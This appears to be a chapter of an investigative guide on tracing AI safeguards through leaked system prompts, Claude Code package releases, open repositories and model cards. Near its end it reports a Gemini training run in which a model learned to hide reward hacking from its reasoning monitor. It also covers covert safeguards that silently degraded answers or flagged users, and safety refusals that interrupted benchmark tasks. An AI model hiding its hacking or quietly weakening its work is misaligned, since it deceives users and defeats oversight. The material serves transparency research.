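The strongest check on a leaked prompt is an official text to compare it against. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analyzes 407 prompts from 62 vendors, taken from four public collections. Only 31 were official, all of them Anthropic's. For 341 prompts, the researchers found no near-duplicate in another collection. Three of the four collections also supplied 47 of the 88 prompts that Lin and colleagues used, so any agreement between the two studies is partly due to shared sources.

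Patsakis and colleagues had both an official prompt and a leaked one for each of five Claude models. They calculated what share of all five-word sequences in each official prompt appeared word for word in its leaked counterpart.

| Model | Official words | Leaked words | Official text found in the leaked file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
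| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |

This measure suits the problem better than the overlap formula because the extra length of the leaked file doesn't lower the score. But it is very sensitive to small edits. If someone changed every tenth word of a prompt, 90% of the words would survive but only half of the five-word runs would. The 38% for Sonnet 4.6 could therefore reflect many small differences or a largely different text. The leaked file might also be an accurate copy of one of the versions Anthropic uses but doesn't publish.

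For the other four models, the match is good evidence that the leaked files contain the real core prompt, especially if the leak came before the official publication, because afterwards a forger could paste in the official text. The leaked files are on average 6.6 times as long as the official ones, and their additional 17,000 or so words can't be checked against any official text. An accurate core makes this additional text more believable, but it doesn't confirm any particular sentence in it.

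The additional text is mostly about tools. Patsakis and colleagues used a simple program to sort the paragraphs by subject. On average, it classed 34.5% of the official text as safety policy and 17.1% as instructions about tools, compared with 8.9% and 57.2% of the leaked text. Multiplying the average shares by the average lengths suggests that the leaked prompts still contain more safety policy, roughly 1,800 words compared with 1,100 in an official prompt. Safety policy makes up a larger share of Anthropic's published prompts because the company leaves out most of the instructions for tools.

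These percentages are rough. In a check of 48 paragraphs, the program had sorted 35 correctly (73%). It was right about only four of the six paragraphs it had labeled safety policy and four of the six it had labeled tools, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 30% and 90% for each label. The check was also automated, and it did not measure how many safety paragraphs the program had put in other categories. The finding that leaked files are mainly about tools probably holds, because the gap is large and the long tool instructions are easy to see in the files. But a difference of a few percentage points in the safety share between two versions would not be evidence of a real change.

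### Why a leaked series exaggerates change

Patsakis and colleagues also measured how much prompts changed between releases. They added the number of words that appeared to the number that disappeared, so a replaced word counts twice.

| Series | Average words added and removed per release |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, official | 1,319 |
| Claude Opus, official | 1,424 |
| Claude, leaked | 15,049 |
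| ChatGPT, leaked | 9,632 |
| Grok, leaked | 1,940 |

The leaked Claude series has more than ten times the turnover of either official series over a similar period. Part of the gap could be real, since the official prompts leave out the tool instructions, which Anthropic may revise heavily. But differences between captures could also produce most of it.

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, has a 3,000-word core prompt and adds 15,000 words of instructions for web search and memory only when a user has both features turned on. A volunteer captures the prompt in March with both features on, in June with both off, and in September with both on again. The prompt appears to lose 15,000 words by June and regain them by September. Even if Larkfield rewrote only one 100-word paragraph in that time, the leaked series would show at least 15,000 words changing at each step.

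Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the largest step in the leaked Claude series, the text gained 16,946 words and lost 9,959. Anthropic's entire published prompt for Opus 4.6 has 2,819 words, so at least 7,140 of the lost words came from outside it. Willison believed the list of tools in Claude's chat app had stayed the same between the two models. Anthropic could still have rewritten the descriptions of those tools, but an unchanged list makes it more likely that the two captures included different blocks.

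Differences in order and formatting add to the problem. If a block moves within a file, a diff usually shows it as deleted and added. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) uses a leaked copy to compare two versions, one of which introduces the rules on lists with a heading and the other with a tag. Anthropic may have changed the markup, or the people who captured the text may have recorded it differently.

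Patsakis and colleagues treat the leaked series as evidence of how unstable leaks are, and warn against reading it as a history of the product. Investigators can still use leaks to study individual safeguards, but they should choose copies from the same collector, product and settings where possible. Before reporting that a rule has been removed, they should search the whole newer file in case the rule has moved. They should also compare two leaked copies of the same version. An 8,000-word difference between versions is not evidence that the company changed anything if two copies of the same version differ by as much.

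A rule's absence from a leaked file is much weaker evidence than its presence. A model is unlikely to invent the same detailed rule in several sessions, but a rule may be missing just because the capture was incomplete.

### Whether prompts have become more protective

Lin and colleagues found that commercial system prompts became longer and more protective of users between 2024 and 2025. They counted an instruction as protective if it promotes, for example, honesty, privacy or the safe handling of dangerous requests, and as problematic if it works against the user. The average number of protective instructions per product rose from 15.0 to 38.4. They left 2026 out of the trend because they had only four products from that year.

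Over the same period, the average length of a prompt rose from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000. Although the number of protective entries more than doubled, their density fell by about a quarter, from about 1.7 per thousand characters to at most 1.3.

The count is closer to what an investigator wants to know, because a model given a rule against helping stalkers still has that rule after the company adds ten pages about spreadsheets. But the count also depends on how much of the prompt someone captured. If leaks from 2024 tended to contain only the core prompt and later ones included the tool instructions, the count would rise even if the companies had written nothing new. Density overcorrects for length, since it falls whenever a company adds a tool. It is mainly useful for showing that the prompts grew faster than their protective content, so the higher count does not show that companies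 gave protection greater priority.

The density of protective entries in a system prompt can depend heavily on which copy is measured. Lin and colleagues found 81 such entries in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, up from 26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their copy of the Opus 4.6 prompt has 102,000 characters, which gives 0.8 entries per thousand characters. A copy from another repository has 237,000 characters, so the same 81 entries would give 0.34 per thousand, assuming that the additional tool definitions contain no protective instructions.

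The averages for 2024 and 2025 also cover different products. A sample with more chatbots would probably contain more protective instructions, since 14 of the 21 products that covered all eight of the study's categories were general-purpose chatbots. Following each company's main chatbot avoids this problem. The number of protective entries rose from 25 to 83 for OpenAI's and from 5 to 21 for xAI's, so changes in the sample don't fully explain the increase. More complete leaks could still explain part of it.

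Neither measure shows how strong a rule is. When Anthropic replaced its short child-safety paragraph with five separate rules, the count would have gone up mostly because there were more sentences. A company can also weaken a rule without changing the count. The May 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4 listed "election material" among the things that Claude does not write, alongside malware and ransomware. The January 2026 prompt for Opus 4.5 drops "election material" from the corresponding sentence but keeps the other items. Each version would count as one protective instruction against malicious code, so a researcher would find the deletion only by comparing the texts.

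The study's figures on problematic instructions are harder to explain by prompt length. The share of products with at least one such instruction fell from 67% in the first quarter of 2025 to 19% in the third, then rose to 29% in the fourth. Longer prompts have more room for both good and bad instructions, so growth in length should have raised the share. But the whole study covers 88 products, so the quarterly groups must be small, and a few unusual prompts could move the share by several points.

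Anthropic's official prompts support part of the trend. Their safety rules become more numerous and more detailed from Opus 4.5 through 4.7, and because the texts are official, there is no doubt about whether they were captured accurately. They don't show whether other companies did the same. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may underrepresent companies that protect their prompts well, and those companies' changes are the hardest to learn about by other means.

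The accuracy of the labels is also unclear. A Claude model proposed candidate instructions, six trained annotators screened them, and three experts settled the final labels. In a calibration exercise on 20 passages, the annotators' agreement rate was 0.933. That figure measures consistency on a small sample, and Lin and colleagues give no error rate for the finished dataset. Their abstract refers to 3,249 instructions, but the final dataset has 2,420 entries. These come from 1,818 passages, some of which count under more than one category.

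The experts kept a problematic label only if all three agreed. This protects companies from unfair accusations but probably makes the total of 74 problematic entries too low. Using Claude for the first pass raises a concern because it was helping to grade prompts written for Claude, and Anthropic's prompts were rated the most protective of any company's. A similar concern led Willison to use an OpenAI model. The annotators could reject Claude's suggestions and add passages it had missed, but missed passages are harder to notice than bad suggestions. Repeating the first pass with another company's model would show whether the ranking depends on using Claude.

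## Reading safeguards out of software packages and code repositories

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, let a model read and edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Their prompts are easier to study than those of chat apps because they assemble much of the prompt on that computer before sending it to the company. Anyone who installs a coding agent can read that text as it is sent.

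Each release has a version number. The package registry that distributes it (npm, in Claude Code's case) records the date and often keeps old releases available for download. *Claude Code Release Pulse* (AR, 2026) counted 385 versions in Anthropic's official changelog between 2 April 2025 and 3 September 2026, or about three every four days. An investigator who finds that a rule changed between two consecutive releases can often date the change to within a day or two. A release may contain instructions for the model, descriptions of the tools it can use, and feature flags. Willison noted in September 2026 that Anthropic's published prompts don't cover Claude Code.

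### Recovering the prompt that a release sends

In *cchistory*, the developer Mario Zechner (2025) described a tool that compares the prompts of any two Claude Code releases. It downloads every release from 1.0.0 onwards and runs each with the message "hello", while another of his programs records what Claude Code sends to Anthropic.

Old releases of Claude Code don't run unmodified, because the program checks at startup whether it is outdated and quits if so. Zechner's script removes this check. The checking function's name can differ between releases, so the script searches for the error message a user would see, works back to the start of the function that contains it, and deletes that function.

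Searching the package for the prompt turns up text with many gaps, which the program fills in as it runs. In a December 2025 release, for instance, the main prompt has only a placeholder called SECURITY_POLICY where the rule on security-related requests belongs.

The recording contains the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the first user message, including instructions that Claude Code adds to that message. Any of these can contain safeguards. Between 1.0.0 and 1.0.67, Anthropic deleted an instruction in the system prompt to explain non-trivial commands to the user. It also deleted an instruction to clean up files created for testing, which someone comparing only the system prompts would have missed because it was in the first user message. Zechner supposed that Claude had been removing files it should have kept, in which case this deletion made the product safer.

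Before comparing two recordings, an investigator should remove text that varies by machine or date. Zechner doesn't describe a step for this, and one of the published diffs includes the name of the temporary folder where the script ran. That name contains a timestamp, so running the same release twice would produce an apparent change. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a capture from 9 December 2025, replaces the working directory, operating system version, date and similar details with placeholders.

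Even a clean recording shows only one configuration. *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (2026), which is based on leaked source code, explains that the program always includes some components and adds others only under certain conditions. The December capture came from a copy running inside the code editor VS Code, and it includes a section of instructions for that editor that a terminal user wouldn't need. It also has an empty bullet point where the package has an instruction about asking the user questions, which the program includes only if the relevant tool is available.

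Other safeguards take effect later in a session. When the model proposes a command, Claude Code uses a smaller model, Haiku, to check whether the command hides a second one. Suppose a user has allowed all commands that begin with "git diff" to run without approval, and the model proposes one with a hidden instruction to upload a file of passwords. Haiku should flag it, and Claude Code then prompts the user for approval. A session containing only "hello" runs no commands, so recording it doesn't capture the instructions for this check. Zechner found them by recording ordinary sessions.

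### Archives that follow every release

Several community archives now do this work automatically. The cchistory site updates every 30 minutes. The software company Piebald extracts text directly from the package within minutes of each release. Its *Claude Code System Prompts* covered 157 versions by 17 April 2026.

Direct extraction finds more than 110 texts, including many that a "hello" would not trigger. Two of them instruct a security monitor that decides whether to block actions the agent takes on its own. Together they have 6,624 tokens (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word), compared with 98 for the rule on security-related requests. The extracted texts are certainly in the package, but that doesn't show that any particular user's copy sends them, so Piebald's description of them as "guaranteed to be exactly what Claude Code uses" is too strong. An investigator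 needs to extract the texts to find everything the package might send, and also run the package to see what one copy does send.

marckrenn (2025), in *Claude Code Changelog*, tracks feature flags as well as prompts, and posts a summary of each release. The notes on data quality are worth reading before using any of these archives. They warn that prompt files get renamed, split and merged between versions, and that the same prompt can appear in several files. A "new" file may therefore contain an old safeguard.

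shuyhere, in *System Prompt Observatory*, puts several companies' agents side by side, with 275 versions of Claude Code, 133 of Google's Gemini CLI and 53 of OpenAI's Codex CLI. But these archives are not independent of each other. marckrenn's extraction builds on cchistory, and shuyhere uses cchistory's data, so one mistake could appear in all three. It is safer to confirm an important finding by downloading the two releases from the registry and repeating the comparison.

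### From Claude Code 1.x to 2.0

Anthropic launched Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* compares its texts with those of an earlier release:

| Text | Lines in 1.x | Lines added | Lines removed | Lines in 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 188 | 7 | 26 | 169 |
| Tool descriptions | 869 | 70 | 88 | 851 |

A change in length is a poor guide to how much of the text changed. Anthropic added or removed 158 lines of the tool descriptions, but they became only 18 lines shorter.

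Most of the edits concern style and working habits. For example, a strict limit of four lines per answer became a general preference for short answers. The main safety edits change the rules for Git. Version 1.x prohibited Claude from changing Git's configuration. Version 2.0 keeps that rule and adds others against running destructive commands that the user hasn't requested, skipping automatic checks, and overwriting the history of a project's main branch. It also restricts changes to earlier commits and prohibits Claude from committing anything unless the user asks.

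The 1.x system prompt already contained the last of these rules, that Claude must never commit changes unless asked, and the diff shows that line as deleted. The new Git rules take up more lines than Anthropic added to the whole system prompt, so they must be in the tool descriptions. An investigator who compared only the system prompts would have reported that Anthropic dropped a safeguard, when it had moved the rule and added stricter ones.

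*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* doesn't identify which 1.x release it compared with 2.0. Anthropic could have made some of the edits in a later 1.x release, so the comparison doesn't show that they all date from the launch of 2.0. Anyone repeating it should record both full version numbers and check the releases in between.

### One security rule across dated copies

The rule on security-related requests is good to trace because several people independently saved copies of it. The copy in *Claude Code system prompt* (iainlane, 2025) helps date the first rewrite.

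| Evidence | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Release 1.0.0 | Refuse to write or explain code that may be used maliciously, even for education; check file names and refuse to work on projects that look malicious |
| iainlane's copy, last edited 2 July 2025 | Help with defensive security only; refuse to create or improve code that may be used maliciously; allow analysis and explanations of vulnerabilities |
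| Release 1.0.67, the latest on 3 August 2025 | Same as July |
| Capture of 9 December 2025 | Help with authorized testing, defense, hacking competitions and education; refuse a list of harmful activities; ask for evidence of authorization before helping with tools that have both good and bad uses |
| Source code leaked in March 2026 | Same as December, word for word |

Anthropic therefore rewrote the rule at least twice, once between release 1.0.0 and 2 July 2025 and once between 3 August and 9 December. Running the releases in each interval would narrow both dates. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* doesn't list the second rewrite among the September edits, which is weak evidence that it came after those edits, since the article shows only a selection of the changes. Piebald's summary of the rule in April 2026 still matches the December text.

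The first rewrite loosened the rule in some ways and tightened it in others. Claude no longer had to refuse to explain suspicious code or judge a project by its file names, but it could now help only with defensive work. Zechner reported that Claude had stopped refusing to modify harmless code, which is consistent with the new wording but could also have resulted from a change of model. The second rewrite is more clearly permissive. In release 1.0.0, Claude was supposed to reject an educational purpose as an excuse, but by December it was one of the contexts in which Claude should help. The new list of prohibited activities, which includes attacks on software supply chains, makes the rule more specific but probably not stricter overall.

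Both the August and December prompts contain the rule twice. If Anthropic deleted one copy, a diff would show a safety rule disappearing even though Claude still received it.

Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a packaging mistake caused the leak, and Fortune (2026) reports a similar accident in February 2025. The leaked files include programmers' comments, which the packages lack because compressing code for release normally removes them. In *source dump of claude code*, a repost of part of the leak, a comment above the security rule assigns it to Anthropic's Safeguards team and requires the team's review, an evaluation and explicit approval before anyone changes it. An edit to this rule is therefore much less likely to be a casual rewording than an edit to, say, the rule on emojis. The comment can't show whether staff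 followed the procedure for the earlier rewrites.

### Prompts and rules in open repositories

Codex CLI and Gemini CLI have public source code, so investigators can read their prompts and run Git's *log*, *diff* and *blame* commands on them without running old releases or waiting for a leak. Willison, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, describes a Codex feature, added in version 0.128.0, that keeps the agent working until it reaches a goal or runs out of budget. He says the feature consists mostly of two prompt files. The program inserts these prompts at the end of a turn, so investigators need to read more than the main prompt.

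Open repositories can also show why a safeguard changed. Suppose a company deletes the sentence "Ask before deleting files" from its agent's prompt. In the commit message, a programmer explains that the app now shows its own warning. In the linked review thread, another programmer objects that the warning doesn't appear when the agent runs unattended. A reader can learn from these records what replaced the safeguard and which users may have lost protection.

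Suppose instead that Larkfield develops the agent privately and copies each finished release to the public repository in one commit. The commit for version 2.4 changes 300 files and has the message "Release 2.4". Its diff still shows the deleted sentence, but the public history lacks the explanation, the objection, and any rule that Larkfield added and removed between releases. *Blame* becomes less useful because every line changed since the last release has the same date and author.

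A commit date shows when text entered the repository, but users receive it only with a later release. An investigator should therefore find the first numbered release that contains the commit. Repositories can also lag behind products. For example, xAI's public collection of Grok's prompts never contained a line that the company blamed for the chatbot's antisemitic answers in July 2025.

OpenAI keeps its Model Spec in a public repository and dates the released versions, so researchers can compare them in the same way. Edits to the Spec change OpenAI's stated policy, rather than a configured safeguard in the next release, as edits to the Codex prompt do. A researcher who finds one kind of edit has reason to look for the other, and the dates may show which came first.

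Anthropic keeps the Claude Code changelog in a repository, so the file's history should show whether the company later updated an old entry to include a change it had left out.

### When the package doesn't match the product

Text in a package may never reach a user, and a user's model may receive text that isn't in the package.

| Problem | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Unused code | Nothing else in the program refers to the text, and it never appears in recorded requests |
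| A flag never switched on | The program checks a flag before using the text, and recordings from many accounts never include it |
| Text chosen by the server | The model knows or follows something that isn't in the recorded request, or requests change while the package stays the same |
| A staged rollout, in which a company releases a change to more users over time | Users of one release get different text, and the share with the new text grows |
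| An A/B test, in which a company gives groups of users different versions to compare the results | Users of one release get different text, and the shares stay steady until the test ends |
| Instructions moved elsewhere | Similar wording appears in another part of the package, or the model still follows the rule after the text has gone |

Feature flags are easy to misread as a list of the company's plans. According to Axios, the leaked Claude Code source had dozens of flags for features that seemed complete but that Anthropic hadn't released. Yet one feature Axios listed, controlling Claude Code from a phone or another browser, was already available to users. A flag's name is a good lead, but an investigator needs a recording or a test before reporting a safeguard as active.

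Willison tested whether OpenAI's server adds text to prompts. When he asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, without sending any instructions, it answered correctly. He then added his own system prompt, "speak french", and got the date in French. Since neither request contained the date, OpenAI must have supplied it. Codex also relies on OpenAI's servers, so the model may read more than Codex's public prompt.

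The test works less well for rules than for facts. Zechner found that Claude Code refused to change a project's license from MIT to GPL, and suspected that a rule on Anthropic's servers was responsible. Training could produce the same refusal, and a recording of the outgoing request can't show which one caused it.

An investigator with only one account can't recognize a staged rollout or an A/B test, and might see a rule appear or disappear and wrongly conclude that Larkfield had changed it for everyone. If 100 Larkfield users record the rules they see in the same release, and 10 have a new rule on Monday, 50 on Friday and all 100 a week later, Larkfield is probably rolling it out in stages. If the number stays near 50 for a month, an A/B test is more likely.

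### A hidden marker in Claude Code

In June 2026, developers found a safeguard in Claude Code that cchistory's method would have missed. thereallo (2026) published an analysis of release 2.1.196, along with the file's hash. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* reports that security researcher Adnane Khan independently confirmed the behavior in that release and two earlier ones.

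When users set Claude Code to send its requests to an address other than Anthropic's, such as a company gateway or a reseller, the program compared the address with about 147 domains, many belonging to Chinese companies or resellers, and 11 keywords associated with AI labs. It also checked whether the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi. It then hid the results in the line that gives the model the date. Slashes instead of hyphens in the date indicated one of those time zones. The apostrophe in "Today's" took one of four nearly identical forms, depending on whether the address matched a domain, a keyword, both or neither. Together, the separator and apostrophe had eight possible combinations, or three bits of information.

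With ordinary settings, the program would have produced a normal date line, as it would have on thereallo's machine. Searching the package for "deepseek", one of the keywords, would have found nothing in the lists because Anthropic had disguised them. Replacing the date with a placeholder would also have erased the slashes, which is a good reason to keep the raw recording. The developers found the marker by taking the program apart and reading its code.

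The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* quotes Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team, who called the marker "an experiment we launched in March". It was meant to stop unauthorized resellers and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). Agentpedia dates the first release with the code, version 2.1.91, to around 3 April. The experiment may have begun in another form in March, or Shihipar may have misremembered, but the release date is better evidence of when this code reached users.

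Shihipar also wrote that the team had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the marker for a while (Ars Technica, 2026). By his account, Anthropic no longer needed the code, though it was still running in June.

Anthropic removed the marker in release 2.1.197 on 1 July. AR counted 5,132 entries in the company's changelog for the period it examined. But The Decoder reports that the notes for 2.1.91 don't mention the check, and Agentpedia reports that those for 2.1.197 don't explicitly mention its removal.

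## Using model cards and system cards as records of safeguards

Developers found the marker in Claude Code because it ran on their own machines. Outsiders have no code to inspect when a safeguard runs on the company's servers or when the company makes a decision about training. A model card or system card may be the only public record of either.

### What only a card records

Anthropic treats the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The model's card lists the protections Anthropic applies for that reason, including classifiers that block requests in real time, controls on who is exempt from them, a bounty program, plans for responding quickly to new jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. An investigator wouldn't find this list in a system prompt or a software package.

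A card can also explain the conditions of a release. Anthropic judged that the model was below its threshold for help with novel weapons, but found the decision much less clear than for earlier models. It therefore added new biology classifiers to Fable 5 and planned to give vetted users access to the full biological capabilities. Someone who only saw the classifiers trigger couldn't have known that Anthropic had added them despite judging the model to be below the threshold.

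Even the capability scores contain evidence about safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a difference in their scores probably comes from the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line coding, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Safety refusals interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over those attempts. Fable 5's score was less than four points lower because Opus 4.8 could often finish them.

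On SWE-bench Pro, which uses problems from real software projects, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. Opus 4.8 scores 11 points below Mythos 5 on that test, so frequent interruptions would probably have lowered Fable 5's score by more than 0.3 points. The classifiers seem to interfere with some kinds of programming much more than others, which someone who read only the safety chapters would miss.

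### Comparing the cards of two models

After saving and hashing both files, an investigator should match their contents by subject, because developers spread information about safeguards across each document. Anthropic describes Fable 5's safeguards in the introduction and the cybersecurity chapter, and discusses one of them again in a chapter on model welfare (whether the model has interests that deserve consideration). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) starts describing mitigations on page 8 and tests of its misuse safeguards on page 55.

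The investigator should next list the safeguards in each card, noting what triggers each one, what happens then, which products and users it covers, and whether the user is told. A list that recorded only whether each safeguard existed would have missed the most controversial change to Fable 5, in which Anthropic kept a safeguard but made it visible.

This work is tedious, and even dedicated readers take shortcuts. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi chose to gloss over material that had changed little since the cards for three earlier models. That is reasonable for a review, but an investigator needs to find small changes in familiar passages.

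If a test or safeguard seems to be missing from the newer card, the investigator should search the whole file for its old name and for distinctive words from its description. The next place to look is the company's other documents. Anthropic, for example, explains the reasons for Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology classifiers in its launch post instead of the card. The Fable 5 card has several items that a simple search could misclassify:

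| Item | What Anthropic reports | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions | The test no longer separates strong models, so future cards will omit it | Dropped, with notice |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | New software runs the model through the tasks | Kept, but scores aren't comparable with earlier cards |
| "AI R&D-4", a capability threshold | A revised threshold, similar in spirit, that Anthropic believes would include several past models | Replaced, not just renamed |
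| ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding programs | No separate scores for Fable 5, because its cybersecurity classifiers block this kind of task | Kept for Mythos 5 only |

At one setting, the old Terminal-Bench software timed out 2.7 times as often as the new software. Comparing Fable 5's score with one from an older card could therefore make the new model look better than it is. The Opus 4.8 score in the Fable 5 card is a safer comparison, but only if Anthropic reran Opus 4.8. For ProgramBench, according to a footnote, Anthropic copied the Opus 4.8 result from that model's own card, and the result came from a near-final version.

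### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page card. A passage on page 13 caused the trouble, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The passage described a safeguard against requests for help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building systems that train large models across many machines.

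Willison (2026) quotes the original passage and credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. Fable 5 would keep answering flagged requests on AI development, but Anthropic would make its answers less useful by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran (with "steering vectors"), or fine-tuning a small number of its weights. This would "not be visible to the user", whereas flagged requests on biology and cybersecurity went visibly to a weaker model. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

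Outsiders would have had great difficulty finding this safeguard any other way. It ran on Anthropic's servers, and the user received a worse answer that looked ordinary. It affected 0.03% of traffic, so a tester who sent 1,000 typical requests would probably not have triggered it. A tester who did trigger it would have needed to know how good the answer should have been to notice.

Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. A spokesperson quoted in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also cited national security, saying the company wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

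These reasons explain the restriction but not why Anthropic kept it secret. In a later statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. It said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner "with very few false positives".

The argument makes some sense. If users get a notice whenever a classifier fires, someone trying to get around it can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. The company may then have to block a wider range of requests, including more innocent ones. But without a notice, innocent users can't tell that the safeguard has affected them, so they can't report mistakes. Outsiders therefore had no good way to check the claim about false positives.

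Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, made one of the fullest objections in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user is "categorically misaligned", and that the method misled Anthropic's own customers. Lambert also found it inconsistent that Anthropic told users when it restricted answers on biology and cybersecurity, but not when it restricted work that could help its competitors, which made the safeguard look like a way to protect its lead.

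Goldman (2026) collected other criticisms in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the nonprofit Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that the safeguard would obstruct people applying AI to diseases such as cancer.

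On 10 June Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Starting that week, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like those on biology and cybersecurity. The company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". It also told Goldman that users might experience more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The change addressed the complaint about secrecy, but not Howard's objection or Neyshabur's. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. Lambert praised the quick response but thought it didn't fully restore trust. A later Anthropic help page, which also covers Fable 5.1, still lists the safeguard on frontier AI development. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.

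Press reports are an imperfect substitute for the original card. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the hidden safeguard had sent requests to a less capable model, but the first version of the card ruled that out. The replacement safeguard was the one that switched to another model.

### Edits after publication

Anthropic revised the card on 11 June. Its changelog records that the safeguard now triggers a switch to an Opus model, but omits that the earlier version was hidden from users. To learn that, a reader needs a copy or quotation of the original passage, or Anthropic's statements about the change.

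The rewritten passage also leaves out the estimate that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic and gives no new figure. The changelog lists the edit only as an updated description. Investigators shouldn't apply the old estimate to the new safeguard, since Anthropic expected that users might see more false positives.

The chapter on model welfare still contains some information about the original safeguard. Anthropic reports there that the first version modified the model's capabilities as it ran. According to the company, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what it calls apparent distress in copies of Mythos 5, but the launched version did not increase that apparent distress. Anthropic noted in the changelog that it kept this account when it rewrote the introduction. It also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard because it considered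 the footnote no longer relevant.

In a second set of edits, on 25 June, Anthropic changed its summary of alignment risk, the risk of serious harm from the model's own misaligned actions, from "low" to "very low". An unofficial copy of the card (Anthropic, 2026), which includes the 11 June edits but not the later ones, still has "low" in the summary. But the body of that copy already describes the risk as "very low", which supports the changelog's explanation that Anthropic was correcting the summary to match. Someone who compared only the summaries might have mistakenly reported that Anthropic had lowered its assessment of the risk 16 days after release.

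The same changelog entry corrects an error about a test called BenchCAD. Anthropic had described a grading change that it hadn't yet made when it produced the published scores. An investigator who relied on the original description would have had the right score but misunderstood how it was graded.

The current file is still dated 9 June on its cover, so investigators should cite the latest changelog date and record the file's hash, as they would for a safety framework that was replaced without a change of label.

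Researchers should also standardize spelling before comparing versions. On 11 June Anthropic changed British spellings to American ones throughout the Fable 5 card, so a diff would show many harmless edits alongside the rewritten safeguard. Any edits that remain after setting aside trivial differences and those listed in the changelog may be silent changes. This comparison requires a copy of each version, and the first version of the card was current for only two days.

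### An accidental penalty in Gemini training

Google disclosed a different kind of information when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Models often write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read this reasoning for signs of cheating. One form is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score during training by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grading. If training penalizes the model for writing about a hack, it may learn to hack without mentioning it.

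In one training run, Google accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for such shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the result as an example of why the company doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's full report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

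If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would fall from about 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking was becoming rarer.

Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the model's thoughts, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This makes it more likely that the penalty caused the drop, although one pair of runs can't show how large the effect would be in other models.

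Because the run was small and wasn't part of any production model, investigators couldn't have discovered the accident by testing Gemini or comparing its prompts. They know about it only because Google disclosed it. Other companies may have made the same mistake without mentioning it in their cards.

### When a card leaves something out

Companies sometimes release a model without a model card or system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. An investigator comparing Google's cards at that point would have found none for the newest model. The missing card was evidence about Google's disclosure, but not about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer safeguards than the model before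 it.

A card can also omit a safeguard because the company describes it elsewhere. Anthropic publishes separate Risk Reports that cover all its models and discuss its protections at length, while a system card focuses on what a new model changes. The company also says it may give less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold if it already has the protections that threshold requires, so a shorter section could mean that Anthropic has more protection than before.

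Omissions are common across the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and business practices. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall may reflect changes to the index, which added indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

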